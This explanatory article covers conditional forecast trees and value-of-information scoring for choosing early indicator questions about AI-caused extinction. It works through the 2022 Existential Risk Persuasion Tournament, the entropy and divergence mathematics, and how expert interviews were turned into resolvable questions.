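# Conditional forecast trees and value-of-information rankings for existential risk

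## Why forecasters look for early questions about a distant risk

A conditional forecast tree is a diagram that links a distant outcome to earlier events by conditional probabilities. The tree ends in an outcome that nobody can check for decades, such as human extinction before 2100, and its branches contain yes-or-no questions that will be answered much sooner. A forecaster estimates how likely each answer is and how much it would change the forecast of the final outcome. A value-of-information ranking then orders the early questions by how much the forecaster expects each answer to change that forecast. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the method, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a group that studies how people make predictions, had already tried on the risk that AI causes human extinction.

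Forecasters look for early questions because forecasts of distant risks get little feedback. Researchers normally judge forecasters by comparing many stated probabilities with what happened. For example, about 70% of the events to which someone gives a 70% chance should occur. Forecasts of extinction by 2100 cannot be checked this way because there is only one case to score, and almost nobody would be left to score it if extinction occurred. The answer also comes generations too late to guide policy. Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* accepts forecasting AI extinction as academic work but rejects its use in public policy, particularly where a policy is costly and the costs fall unevenly. Early questions reveal some of the assumptions behind a forecast for 2100, and events will test some of those within years, though this does not make the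 forecast itself more reliable.

Forecasters can easily write early questions, but choosing among them is hard. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a trade-off between rigour, meaning that a question will have a clear answer soon, and relevance to the risk. Whether the Red Sox will win the 2030 World Series is a rigorous question, but it is useless for forecasting what AI will do. Whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 is relevant, but nobody can confirm that the answer is "no" until 2070.

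Karger and colleagues proposed that experts nominate clusters of early indicators that correlate strongly with the long-run outcome but only weakly with one another. Forecasters would predict the long-run outcome itself under reciprocal scoring, in which a team of people with good records predicts the median judgement of another such team and learns its score within days. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two teams may agree because they share a misconception, and that there is no objective way to tell whether the experts are nominating good indicators. Conditional trees were proposed as a remedy for haphazard nomination, because anyone who builds a tree must put a number on the link between each early question and the outcome.

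### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament showed the need for better questions. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger traced the project to the summer of 2021. The philosopher Toby Ord had recently published personal estimates of the main threats to humanity, and the COVID-19 pandemic had made one of those threats vivid. Karger and the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock could find no systematic survey of what a large group of people thought about these threats. Existing estimates also used definitions of AI risk that ranged from mild annoyance to extinction, so the organisers spent about six months on definitions alone.

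The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 forecasters. According to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, 89 were experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological risk, and 80 were superforecasters. Superforecasters are generalists with a strong record of accuracy on short-range questions, in this case from Good Judgment Project tournaments, where typical questions concerned the winner of a foreign election or the price of gold. That record is evidence of skill at forecasting a year or two ahead, which may or may not carry over to questions about 2100.

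Participants first forecast alone. They revised their numbers in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, revised again in teams that mixed the two, and finally reviewed other teams' conclusions. At each stage they wrote down their reasons, which came to more than five million words. Everyone forecast the long-run risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and each also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions. The organisers used reciprocal scoring to reward accuracy on the long-run questions.

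The table gives the headline forecasts for 2100. "Catastrophe" means the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years.

| Outcome by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from non-human causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | almost identical |
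| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |

The experts' estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger pointed out that the two groups agreed on asteroids, where the past supplies a base rate. The experts were therefore not simply more pessimistic about everything. Months of debate did little to close the gap on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) acknowledged that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active and even with money on offer for persuading others.

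The 45 shorter questions mostly could not explain the disagreement between experts and superforecasters. The organisers defined an advanced AI system by a list of capabilities, and experts expected one by 2046 and superforecasters by 2060. Experts expected an AI to have written three New York Times bestsellers by 2038, and superforecasters by 2050. Karger regarded this as remarkable agreement between groups that differed so much on the danger. They were further apart on economic growth, where experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, and superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. But a difference on a question does not show that the answer would change anyone's forecast of extinction. To learn that, the organisers would have had to ask for forecasts of extinction given each answer, and they did not do this for AI in the main tournament.

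Domain experts commented fairly loosely on a draft of the tournament's questions, which McCaslin and colleagues think improved the set but did not identify the most informative questions. The first 38 of the 172 questions to resolve did not settle whom to believe about long-run risk either. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on those questions and their views on long-run risk.

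### The ultimate question and its probabilities

FRI kept the tournament's definition of AI extinction in its later work on trees. The ultimate question, U, is whether the human population will fall below 5,000 before 2100 with AI as a direct or proximate cause. AI counts as a cause if the collapse would not have happened, or would have been extremely unlikely, without AI's substantial involvement within the year before the event.

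U is defined narrowly. It would resolve no if a disaster killed 99% of humanity, because some 80 million people would survive. It would also resolve no if AI systems took permanent control but left most people alive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey with a different threshold, catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the world's population, so its forecasts are not interchangeable with forecasts of U.

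An indicator question, c, is an earlier yes-or-no question whose answer may change the forecast of U. Many sources call it a crux. For a given forecaster, P(U) is the current forecast of U, P(c) is the probability that c resolves yes, and P(U|c) is the conditional forecast, meaning the forecast of U assuming c resolves yes.

The law of total probability ties them together. Either c happens or it does not, so the overall chance of U is the average of the two conditional forecasts, with each weighted by the chance of its condition:

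P(U) = P(c) × P(U|c) + P(not c) × P(U|not c)

Suppose a forecaster gives c a 20% chance, and gives U a 10% chance if c happens and a 2.5% chance if it does not. Out of 1,000 possible futures, c happens in 200, and 20 of those end in extinction. Of the 800 in which c does not happen, another 20 end in extinction. P(U) is therefore 40 in 1,000, or 4%.

An interviewer need not ask for all four numbers, because any three fix the other. Rearranging the formula gives the forecast of U if c fails to happen:

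P(U|not c) = [P(U) − P(c) × P(U|c)] ÷ [1 − P(c)]

With the numbers above, that is (0.04 − 0.02) ÷ 0.80, or 2.5% again.

The same formula limits how alarming an indicator can be. A probability cannot be negative, so P(c) × P(U|c) can never exceed P(U). Dividing both sides by P(c) × P(U) gives

P(U|c) ÷ P(U) ≤ 1 ÷ P(c)

The left-hand side is the relative risk, or how many times more likely U becomes if c happens. Our forecaster's relative risk is 2.5, and the ceiling is 5. Had the conditional forecast been 25%, the 200 futures with c would contain 50 extinctions, but the forecaster expected only 40 in the whole thousand. Those forecasts would not be coherent, meaning consistent with the rules of probability. A forecaster's relative risk reaches the ceiling only if they believe U cannot happen without c.

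If a forecaster thinks an event is 50% likely, learning that it happened can at most double their forecast of the risk. An event with a chance of one in a thousand could multiply the forecast many times over, but it will probably never happen, in which case the forecaster learns almost nothing. Karger and colleagues illustrate this tradeoff with war in Asia. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise the risk of nuclear extinction, but they put its chance below one in 100,000. Naval skirmishes in the South China Sea are much more likely, perhaps 1% to 10%, but would hardly change the forecast. Useful indicators lie somewhere between these extremes, and the value-of-information score is meant to find them by weighing the size of each possible change in the forecast against its probability.

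In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 13% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070, which the survey defined as AI that could cheaply replace human labour or transform the world to a similar degree. Among the superforecasters who took the survey, the median forecast of extinction from AI by 2100 had been 0.225%. Their median forecast of extinction if AGI arrives by 2070 was 1%. With these numbers, the formula gives a risk of about 0.11% if AGI does not arrive by 2070. The relative risk is 4.4, below the ceiling of 7.7. These results give only a rough picture of the group's views, and perhaps no one in the group holds all of them, because the three medians may come from three different people. The survey question also did not use the tournament's definition of extinction.

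Individuals sometimes break the rules of probability too. The survey asked for the chance that world output would exceed its previous record by more than 15% in some year, first by 2070 and then by 2100. Growth that meets the 2070 deadline also meets the 2100 one, so the probability for 2100 cannot be lower. Yet Hadshar reports superforecaster medians of 3.8% for 2070 and 3% for 2100. The medians can fall in that order only if at least one of the 78 respondents gave the earlier deadline a higher chance.

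### From one question to a tree

A tree applies the same law repeatedly. In 2022, Karger and colleagues drew a hypothetical tree with two indicator questions: whether AI would score above 70% on APPS, a set of programming problems, by 2030, and whether annual world economic growth would exceed 15% by 2045. The final outcome was an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070, a looser target than U. Each complete combination of answers is a scenario, and its probability is the product of the probabilities along its branches.

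| AI passes 70% on APPS | Growth exceeds 15% | Chance of scenario | Catastrophe in that scenario | Contribution to total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 22.5% | 20% | 4.5% |
| Yes | No | 27.5% | 8% | 2.2% |
| No | Yes | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |
| No | No | 45% | 1% | 0.45% |

The contributions add up to a forecast of 7.4%. A yes to the programming question would raise it to 13.4%, and a no would lower it to 1.4%. Since both answers are equally likely in the example, a yes could at most double the forecast, to 14.8%, and the programming question comes close. For comparison, the paper gives a second tree that opens with the Red Sox question. Its two halves are identical, so the result of the baseball season doesn't change any later forecast.

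These trees are a simple kind of Bayesian network, a diagram in which each uncertain event has probabilities that depend on the events with arrows leading into it. A full network can have many crossing arrows and takes some training to build, but McCaslin and colleagues found that their interviewees could learn the basics of a tree in about ten minutes. In their example, learning that someone is vaccinated halves the estimated chance of infection, and then learning that the person was exposed multiplies it by 3.5. These factors are consistent only if at most 29% of vaccinated people have been exposed. The links need not be causal, and the interviewers did not ask whether they were. A falling barometer is a good indicator of a storm, but holding the needle still would not prevent the storm. Likewise, a high-ranking question about AI may indicate a danger without offering any way to reduce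 it.

In the Delphi method, a related technique, experts answer a questionnaire separately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own answers. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* used it with 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 areas of AI risk carried at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. A Delphi panel of this kind answers questions that the organisers have already chosen. It does not by itself reveal which earlier event would change a panel member's answer, which is what forecasters use a tree to find. The two methods are easy to combine. Karger and colleagues wanted forecasting teams to record their judgements and reasons separately, as in a Delphi panel, before they began to argue.

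## How the value-of-information score is calculated

A tree sets out how each answer would change a forecast, but someone who has drawn one still needs a way to rank its questions. The value-of-information score (VOI) does this by averaging the movements that the two answers would cause, each weighted by its chance:

VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U|c) ‖ P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U|not c) ‖ P(U))

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard statistical measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a yes-or-no outcome it compares a new forecast with an old one:

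KL(new ‖ old) = new × log₂(new ÷ old) + (1 − new) × log₂[(1 − new) ÷ (1 − old)]

With base-2 logarithms, the result is in bits. One bit is the amount a person learns from seeing how a fair coin landed.

McCaslin and colleagues interpret the divergence as a gain in expected log score. A forecaster's log score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred. The forecaster from the previous section gives c a 20% chance and U a 4% chance, which rises to 10% if c happens and falls to 2.5% if it does not. If c happens and U then occurs, the new forecast of 10% scores log₂(10 ÷ 4) = 1.32 bits higher than the old forecast of 4%. If c happens and U does not occur, the new forecast scores 0.093 bits lower, because it gave 90% to the true outcome and the old one gave 96%. Once c has happened, the forecaster gives U a 10% chance, so the expected gain is (0.10 × 1.32) − (0.90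 × 0.093), or about 0.048 bits.

If c does not happen, the forecast drops from 4% to 2.5%, and the same steps give an expected gain of 0.0049 bits. Weighting the two by their chances gives the score:

VOI = 0.2 × 0.0484 + 0.8 × 0.0049 = 0.0136 bits

The score is never negative, and it is zero only if neither answer would change the forecast. It applies to one person at one time, because it is calculated entirely from that person's probabilities. A separate calculation, the value of discrimination, measures whether an answer would bring two people's forecasts closer together.

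### Why the score equals an expected fall in uncertainty

The same number can be reached by another route, through entropy. The entropy of a forecast p measures how uncertain it leaves the forecaster:

H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is zero when p is 0% or 100% and peaks at one bit when p is 50%. Our forecaster starts at 4%, which has an entropy of 0.2423 bits. A yes would raise the entropy to 0.4690 bits, and a no would lower it to 0.1687 bits. The weighted average of these two values is 0.2287 bits, so the forecaster expects learning the answer to reduce uncertainty by 0.0136 bits, the same VOI as before.

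To see why the two always agree, split each divergence into two parts:

KL(new ‖ old) = −H(new) − [new × log₂(old) + (1 − new) × log₂(1 − old)]

The next step is to average the divergence over the two answers. The old forecast is the same for both answers, so only "new" varies within the square brackets. By the law of total probability, the average of the new forecasts is the old forecast. Averaging therefore replaces "new" with "old" inside the brackets, and the bracketed part with its minus sign becomes H(old). So the average divergence is H(old) minus the average of H(new), which is the expected fall in entropy.

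The score also equals the mutual information between c and U, which compares the probability of each combination of answers with the probability it would have if the two questions were unrelated. In our example, "c and U" has a probability of 2%, or 20 futures in 1,000. If c and U were unrelated, it would be 20% of 4%, or 8 futures in 1,000. Mutual information is the sum, over all four combinations, of the actual probability times the logarithm of its ratio to the unrelated probability. P(c) cancels inside each ratio, leaving the formula at the top of this section. Mutual information is symmetric, so the forecaster would learn exactly as much about c from U as about U from c.

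*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models choose informative questions. It defines VOI as the expected fall in entropy and notes that this equals mutual information. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from mutual information and includes code to calculate it. The code is described as giving an answer in bits but uses base-10 logarithms, which doesn't affect rankings but means the output must be multiplied by about 3.3 to convert it to bits.

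A more important difference is that the post allows incoherent forecasts. If thinking about c has changed someone's mind about U, the post treats the inconsistency as a sign that the question is informative. In its example, an expert starts at 10% but gives conditional forecasts that imply 13%. If both conditional forecasts were 13%, the answer to c would make no difference, yet the formula would still give the question a positive score, equal to 1.4% of the expert's initial uncertainty. The score would measure the effect of thinking about the question instead of the effect of learning its answer. McCaslin and colleagues avoided this by asking for only three of the four probabilities and prompting people to revise incoherent answers.

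### Percent of maximum VOI

Raw VOI is hard to compare between people who start from different forecasts. A question can't remove more uncertainty than a person starts with, so the highest possible VOI is the entropy of the starting forecast, which a question reaches only if its answer settles U. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of Adeeb, whose P(U) is one in a million. Even the best possible question has a VOI of only about 0.00002 bits for him.

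Percent of maximum VOI corrects for this:

Percent of maximum VOI = 100 × VOI ÷ H(P(U))

Our forecaster's question scores 0.0136 ÷ 0.2423, or 5.6%, which means the forecaster expects the answer to remove 5.6% of their uncertainty about U.

In the study by McCaslin and colleagues, the superforecasters' average P(U) was 0.25% and the concerned experts' was 16.8%. A question can remove at most 0.025 bits of uncertainty for a person at 0.25% and 0.65 bits for a person at 16.8%, about 26 times as much. Ranking by average raw VOI in a mixed group would therefore mostly reflect the views of the most worried people. The percentage puts everyone on the same scale, but it doesn't show how much anyone learns in absolute terms. For example, a question that scores 25% for someone at 0.1% provides fewer bits than one that scores 1% for someone at 16.8%.

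One superforecaster's answers in that study produced a very high percentage. The question was whether, by 2030, AI systems would be preventing a substantial number of people from doing things such as voting, moving freely or using their money. The superforecaster gave this a 0.5% chance, but said that it would raise their forecast of extinction, P(U), from 0.1% to 10%.

First find the forecast if the event does not happen:

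P(U|not c) = (0.001 − 0.005 × 0.10) ÷ 0.995 = 0.0503%

A no would therefore halve the forecast. The two divergences are 0.5289 bits for a yes and 0.000219 bits for a no, so

VOI = 0.005 × 0.5289 + 0.995 × 0.000219 = 0.00286 bits

The entropy of a 0.1% forecast is 0.01141 bits. Dividing gives 25%.

An event with a chance of one in 200 can be expected to resolve a quarter of the respondent's uncertainty because it separates the dangerous futures from the safe ones better than most events could. P(c) × P(U|c) is 0.05%, which is half of the respondent's total P(U). In their view, then, this event happens first in half of all the futures in which AI causes extinction.

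The other respondents gave the event a much higher probability, 18% on average, and on average hardly changed their forecasts. Suppose instead that another person also starts at 0.1%, gives the event an 18% chance, and says it would double their forecast to 0.2%. If the event did not happen, their forecast would fall to 0.078%.

| | Rare event, large update | Likelier event, small update |
|---|---|---|
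| P(U) | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| P(c) | 0.5% | 18% |
| P(U given c) | 10% | 0.2% |
| P(U given not c) | 0.050% | 0.078% |
| VOI | 0.00286 bits | 0.00013 bits |
| Percent of maximum VOI | 25% | 1.2% |

The second forecaster thinks the event is 36 times as likely as the first does, yet their score for the question is less than a twentieth as high. But the first forecaster's high score depends on very fine judgements. If the first forecaster had put the event's chance at one in 1,000 instead of one in 200, and kept the conditional forecast at 10%, the score would have dropped from 25% to 4.7%.

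### What a single answer does to uncertainty

The first respondent's uncertainty would fall by a quarter on average, but neither answer would reduce it by exactly that amount. In 199 cases out of 200, the event does not happen and entropy falls by 45%. In the remaining case, the forecast rises from 0.1% to 10% and entropy rises about fortyfold, from 0.0114 to 0.4690 bits, because the respondent was almost sure that AI would not cause extinction and would now be much less sure.

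A footnote by McCaslin and colleagues gets this point wrong. It equates the divergence for a yes answer alone with the fall in entropy after a yes. For this respondent the divergence is 0.5289 bits, but entropy rises by 0.4576 bits. Dai and colleagues give the correct relation for a single answer:

H(old) − H(new) = KL(new ‖ old) + log₂[old ÷ (1 − old)] × (new − old)

For a yes, the extra term on the right is −9.964 × 0.099, or −0.9865 bits. Adding the divergence of 0.5289 bits gives a fall of −0.4576 bits, which is a rise. For a no, the extra term is +0.00496 bits. Weighted by the chances of the two answers, the extra terms are −0.00493 and +0.00493. They always cancel because the average of the new forecasts equals the old one. The error therefore doesn't change the study's scores, since each score averages over both answers.

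The distinction matters when measuring how informative an event was after it has happened. Dai and colleagues imagine someone who is 90% confident that a candidate will win an election, until a scandal lowers that to 50%. The news is worth −0.531 bits when measured by the fall in entropy, as if the person had lost information. The divergence is 0.737 bits, which better fits the ordinary idea of important news. For this reason, among others, they use the divergence to estimate VOI from market prices.

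### Other ways to measure an informative question

Kullback-Leibler divergence is one of several measures that researchers use to judge questions, and the choice of measure can change the ranking. Nelson (2005) compared the main measures in *Finding useful questions*. They all average the value of a question's possible answers, but they calculate that value differently.

A likelihood ratio compares how probable an answer is under one hypothesis with how probable it is under the other, dividing the larger probability by the smaller. Absolute change is the number of percentage points by which the answer moves the forecast, in either direction. Squared change is the square of that number, so one large movement counts for more than several small ones that add up to the same total. *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (Frankel and Kamenica, 2019) examines squared change alongside divergence.

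Nelson used an imaginary planet to find cases where the measures disagree. In one case, 70% of the inhabitants are gloms and 30% are fizos. All gloms and 62% of fizos wear a hula hoop, while 28% of gloms and 78% of fizos drink iced tea. A visitor who wants to know an inhabitant's species can ask about the hoop or the tea. The table gives the value of each question. The figures for squared change and the likelihood ratio were calculated from Nelson's probabilities.

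| Measure, averaged over answers | Hula hoop | Iced tea | Better question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | 0.221 bits | 0.160 bits | Hoop |
| Squared change | 0.062 | 0.045 | Hoop |
| Absolute change | 0.158 | 0.211 | Tea |
| Likelihood ratio | Infinite | 3.1 | Hoop |

If the inhabitant has no hoop, which happens 11% of the time, it is certainly a fizo. Otherwise the chance that it is a glom rises from 70% to 79%. The tea question moves the forecast from 70% to either 45% or 88%, but never to certainty. Absolute change gives the tea question a higher score because it counts every percentage point equally. Divergence and squared change give more weight to the certainty that the hoop question occasionally provides.

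The likelihood ratio also scores the hoop higher here, but for a bad reason. It gives infinite value to any question that has a chance of ruling out a hypothesis, however small. Nelson illustrated the problem by recording the features of about 500 people on a university campus. Asking about hair length would let someone guess a passer-by's gender correctly 93% of the time, compared with 59% for asking about a beard. The likelihood ratio still ranks the beard question higher, because no woman in the sample had a beard.

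The same flaw would be serious in a ranking of extinction risks. Suppose a forecaster puts P(U) at 0.1% and gives a one-in-a-million chance to an event that would make extinction certain. The event's average likelihood ratio is infinite, but its VOI is less than 0.1% of the maximum, because the forecaster thinks it almost certainly won't happen.

People's judgements also seem to conflict with the likelihood ratio. Nelson asked students to rank four questions about a planet's inhabitants by usefulness. Of the 148 who gave usable answers, 32% ranked them in exactly the order implied by divergence, 27% in the order implied by absolute change, and none in the order implied by the likelihood ratio. This was a small puzzle with stated probabilities, so it is only weak evidence about how experts choose questions on AI, but it suggests that VOI is close to what people ordinarily mean by a useful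 question.

Frankel and Kamenica give a more principled reason to reject absolute change. They call a measure of information valid if it matches the value of news in at least one possible decision, and they prove that any valid measure has three properties. It is zero for news that leaves beliefs unchanged, it is never negative, and its expected total for two pieces of news does not depend on the order in which they arrive.

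Absolute change fails on order. Suppose a forecaster begins at 50% and will receive both a hint, which moves the forecast to 25% or 75%, and the full truth. If the truth comes first, the forecast moves 50 points and the hint then adds nothing. If the hint comes first, the forecast moves 25 points, and the truth then moves it by a further 37.5 points on average, making 62.5 in all. The forecaster has learned the same things, but the total has changed. With divergence the total is one bit in either order. (This does not mean that forecasters can add up the separate scores of two questions, since both may carry the same news.)

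Squared change and divergence both pass all three tests. Each valid measure of information has a matching measure of uncertainty. For divergence it is entropy, and for squared change it is variance, which for a yes-or-no outcome is p × (1 − p). An analyst can use either pair but cannot mix them, for instance by measuring movement with squared change and the remaining uncertainty with entropy. Which pair to prefer depends on what the forecasts are for, not on the mathematics.

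### Informative questions that change no decision

In 1966 the decision analyst Ronald Howard used "value of information" to mean the average amount a decision-maker gains by learning something before choosing what to do. If every possible answer leads to the same choice, the information is worth nothing in this sense, however surprising it is. The score used to rank questions about extinction, by contrast, doesn't include choices, costs or benefits, so a question can score highly and still be useless to a given decision-maker.

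Frankel and Kamenica illustrate this with a choice between two actions, where the better one depends on whether a probability is above a threshold. News has value only if it moves the forecast across that threshold. If the threshold is 50%, moving from 49% to 90% is worth a good deal, but moving from 51% to 90% is worth nothing because the decision-maker would have taken the same action anyway.

For example, a government might share our forecaster's P(U) of 4% and have the option to buy a safeguard that would certainly prevent U. The safeguard costs 1% as much as the loss it would prevent, so it is worth buying if P(U) is above 1%. Learning the answer to c would move the forecast to 10% or 2.5%. Both are above 1%, so the government would buy the safeguard whatever the answer, as it would have without asking. The question therefore has no value for this decision, even though it scores 5.6%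 of maximum VOI.

A second question might have a 10% chance of showing that the risk is only 0.5%, and otherwise leave the forecast at about 4.4%. It scores 1.6% of maximum VOI. If the risk turned out to be 0.5%, the government would cancel the purchase, because it would cost 1% of the loss and have an expected benefit of only 0.5% of the loss. The decision value is a tenth of the difference, or 0.05% of the loss, which could be a lot of money. The government should pay for the second question and ignore the first, even though the first has the higher VOI.

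The two ideas are closely related. For yes-or-no outcomes, Frankel and Kamenica show that every valid measure is a weighted total of the decision values at all thresholds. Squared change weights all thresholds equally, while divergence gives a threshold r a weight of 1 ÷ [r × (1 − r)], which is very large near 0% and 100%. A threshold of 0.1% gets about 250 times the weight of a threshold of 50%. VOI can therefore be read as a question's value to people facing many different decisions, with more weight on those whose thresholds for acting are near 0% or 100%.

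The score depends on how uncertainty is measured. The respondent's question that scored 25% using entropy would score only 4.9% using squared change and variance. Entropy gives more weight to changes in small probabilities, which seems reasonable for extinction, where a move from 0.1% to 1% might justify a large change in policy and a move from 50% to 51% probably would not. The 25% is a quarter of the uncertainty as measured by entropy, not a quarter of the risk or of what a government needs to know.

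Forecasters still have a good reason to prefer the general VOI score at an early stage, because it needs only three probabilities and can produce a shortlist of questions before anyone has agreed on a policy. To calculate a decision value, they would have to list the available policies, estimate how well each would work, and put a number on how bad human extinction would be. Someone with a particular decision to make would then need to check which answers to the shortlisted questions would change it.

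### Questions that come too close to the outcome

The VOI formula also does not include the date when c resolves, so two questions with the same probabilities have the same score even if one resolves in 2030 and the other in 2099. An easy way to get a high score is therefore to ask about U itself in slightly different words.

Suppose a forecaster's P(U) is 0.1%, and the proposed question is whether AI will reduce the population below 5,000 before 2095. This question is the same as U except that its deadline is five years earlier. If the forecaster thinks that 90% of the risk falls before 2095, the question scores 87% of maximum VOI. A yes would settle U, but only after the population had fallen below 5,000, which is too late to help prevent it.

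Less obvious restatements also score highly. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' medians were 2% for a catastrophe in which AI kills a tenth of humanity and 0.38% for extinction. If we treat these medians as one person's views and assume that extinction could not happen without such a catastrophe, the catastrophe question scores 61% of maximum VOI. With the experts' medians, 12% and 3%, it scores 50%. The question is informative because U cannot happen without the catastrophe, but the catastrophe might begin only months before extinction, and the question could stay open until 2100.

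Mutual information inherently favours late questions. If an early event affects U only by making a later event more likely, the early event can never score higher than the later one, and it will usually score lower because some of its effect fades along the way. When a forecaster ranks all questions together regardless of date, the ones that give the least warning will therefore tend to rank highest.

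In practice, researchers restrict which questions may compete. *The promise of conditional forecasting* bans questions whose criteria overlap with those of U, such as "U happens and so does something else". Dai and colleagues tell language models to ask about a different observable event, not to submit the original question with an earlier deadline or tighter criteria. McCaslin and colleagues rank questions that resolve by 2030 separately from those that resolve between 2031 and 2070, so an early sign of danger does not compete with a later one. These rules remove plain restatements, but researchers still face a harder judgement about events such as a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, which is clearly different from extinction but may come too late to be a useful warning.

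## How interviews and scenario combinations become a tree

A value-of-information score can rank only questions that someone has already thought of. To find better ones, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters for an hour each. They turned the interviewees' ideas into forecasting questions, filtered them, and asked forecasters to consider four of the most informative in every possible combination. The work ran from May 2022 to the spring of 2024.

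The researchers used recommendations from funders and colleagues to find experts who disagreed about how soon advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. Thirteen of the 21 experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 above 10%, and only one put it below 1%. (The median expert in the 2022 tournament gave 3%.) The researchers added the three superforecasters, who all gave less than 10%, to include people who were less worried. They did not need a representative sample to test whether interviews produce good questions, but the questions mostly reflect what worried people would regard as a warning.

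### Inside the interview

The interviewer explained the exercise with a drawing of a small tree, then asked for the interviewee's forecast of U, without asking about the reasons for it. Many interviewees hesitated to give a number. Under the script, interviewers should say that a rough figure will do, but should not accept a forecast that depends on a condition, such as humanity doing nothing further about the problem.

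Most of the remaining time went on choosing events. The interviewer named a date, usually 2030, and asked what could happen by then that would most raise the interviewee's forecast of U. The interviewee had to consider the event at least 10% likely, but could assume that an earlier event in the tree had already happened. After five or ten minutes of brainstorming, the interviewer read the ideas back. The interviewee picked the best one, or joined several with "and" or "or", and gave a new forecast of U assuming it had happened. The interviewer added this to a diagram that both could see and moved on to a later date, by default 2050 and then 2070. If someone started with a very high forecast, the interviewer could ask for events that would lower it instead.

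One interviewee's ideas, coded CX, illustrate such a path. By 2030, AI would shut large numbers of people out of some important part of administrative life, for instance by blacklisting them. By 2050, AI systems controlling weapons or other physical equipment would cause deaths. The response would be inadequate in both cases. By 2070, there would still be no aligned AGI (AGI that reliably pursues the goals its developers intend).

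The interviewers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the "highest value" questions. They did not explain how they would measure value, and they had not yet developed percent of maximum VOI, the score later used to rank the ideas, so nobody could aim for it. On average, the events that experts chose multiplied their forecasts of U by 1.89, a modest change given that an event with a 10% chance could multiply a forecast by as much as 10.

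### What the interviewers would change

The interviewers later thought they should also have asked how likely each event was. Without that probability, nobody can calculate a question's VOI during the interview or notice that a conditional forecast is higher than the rules of probability allow. One interviewee gave incoherent probabilities for three events. The published interview script now includes that question.

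The interviewers also began with 2030, 2050 and 2070 to match the tournament, but these dates were poorly suited to people who expected powerful AI within a few years. Some early interviews produced less useful material as a result. The interviewers then let people choose their own dates.

Interviewees tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events over milder, more likely ones. The 10% minimum probability may have made this worse, if people treated it as a target. The interviewers considered raising it, partly because experts sometimes give dangers in their own field higher probabilities than superforecasters do. A superforecaster may therefore think an event is too unlikely to be informative even though an expert gives it a 10% chance.

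The interviewers also often ran out of time, and they soon stopped asking people to rank other interviewees' ideas. Dropping the third event would save 10 to 15 minutes. Some interviewees, mostly older professors, would not follow the format, which made their ideas hard or impossible to turn into questions. But several experts said that working through successive dates had made them think in new ways. The interviewers never tried starting at the latest date and working backwards. They expect that this would produce different answers, though not necessarily better ones.

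### From an idea to a question that can be settled

An eight-person team wrote the finished questions from the interview notes. The interviewers did not ask the experts to do this, which takes a long time and requires a different skill. For each idea, one writer drafted several versions and considered how each might resolve yes or no for the wrong reason, how easily someone could check the answer, and how much effort forecasters would need to answer it. The original interviewer made the final decision. The writers also adjusted thresholds and removed conditions that would have made an answer nearly certain in advance.

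The researchers count 75 questions from this process, but 15 of the 75 on their published list are ideas without finished wording. They set aside three of those 15 because they were too similar to others.

The blacklist idea became a question called CX30. It resolves yes if, by 2030, AI systems do at least one of the following in some country:

- for a year, keep at least 1% of the population from a substantial part of their money, or freeze domestic assets worth at least 0.5% of GDP;
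- prevent at least 5% of the voting-age citizens of a liberal democracy from taking part in a national election;
- restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months;
- restrict access to the internet, or to legal parts of it, for more than 10% of the population for three months;
- legally restrict more than 5% of citizens' access to certain housing or jobs for a year.

The writers compared these thresholds with existing restrictions. For example, felony convictions bar about 2.5% of the US voting-age population from voting, which is half the threshold for elections.

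These conditions are much easier to check than the original idea, but they leave out parts of it. The interviewee imagined an event that caused significant harm and met with an inadequate response, such as a poor workaround or measures taken for show. CX30 has no condition about the response. It also depends on how many people are affected rather than how badly, so a fairly minor restriction can qualify if it is widespread. It doesn't require anyone to have lost control of an AI either, so a government that deliberately used AI to keep a tenth of its people off a legal website for three months would arguably satisfy it.

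The missing response matters because it could determine whether the event raises or lowers the forecast of extinction. After the study came out, a reader asked why experts thought extinction more than twice as likely with such an event as without it, when a warning might frighten governments into acting. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that those experts might expect little public reaction to this kind of event. In a separate study, a largely overlapping group of worried participants said that incidents in which AI killed many people or did great damage would lower their forecasts of extinction, mostly because people would respond. The interviewee behind CX30 had specified a poor response, but forecasters who saw only the finished question had to guess what the response would be.

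The writers kept the world's response as a condition in CX50, which came from the same interviewee's idea for 2050. CX50 resolves yes if AI kills more than a million people in a year without any human in control having intended it, and a panel of experts then judges, within two years, that the world's response has cut the chance of a similar incident over the following three years by less than 10%. This is closer to what the interviewee meant, but every added condition makes a yes less likely.

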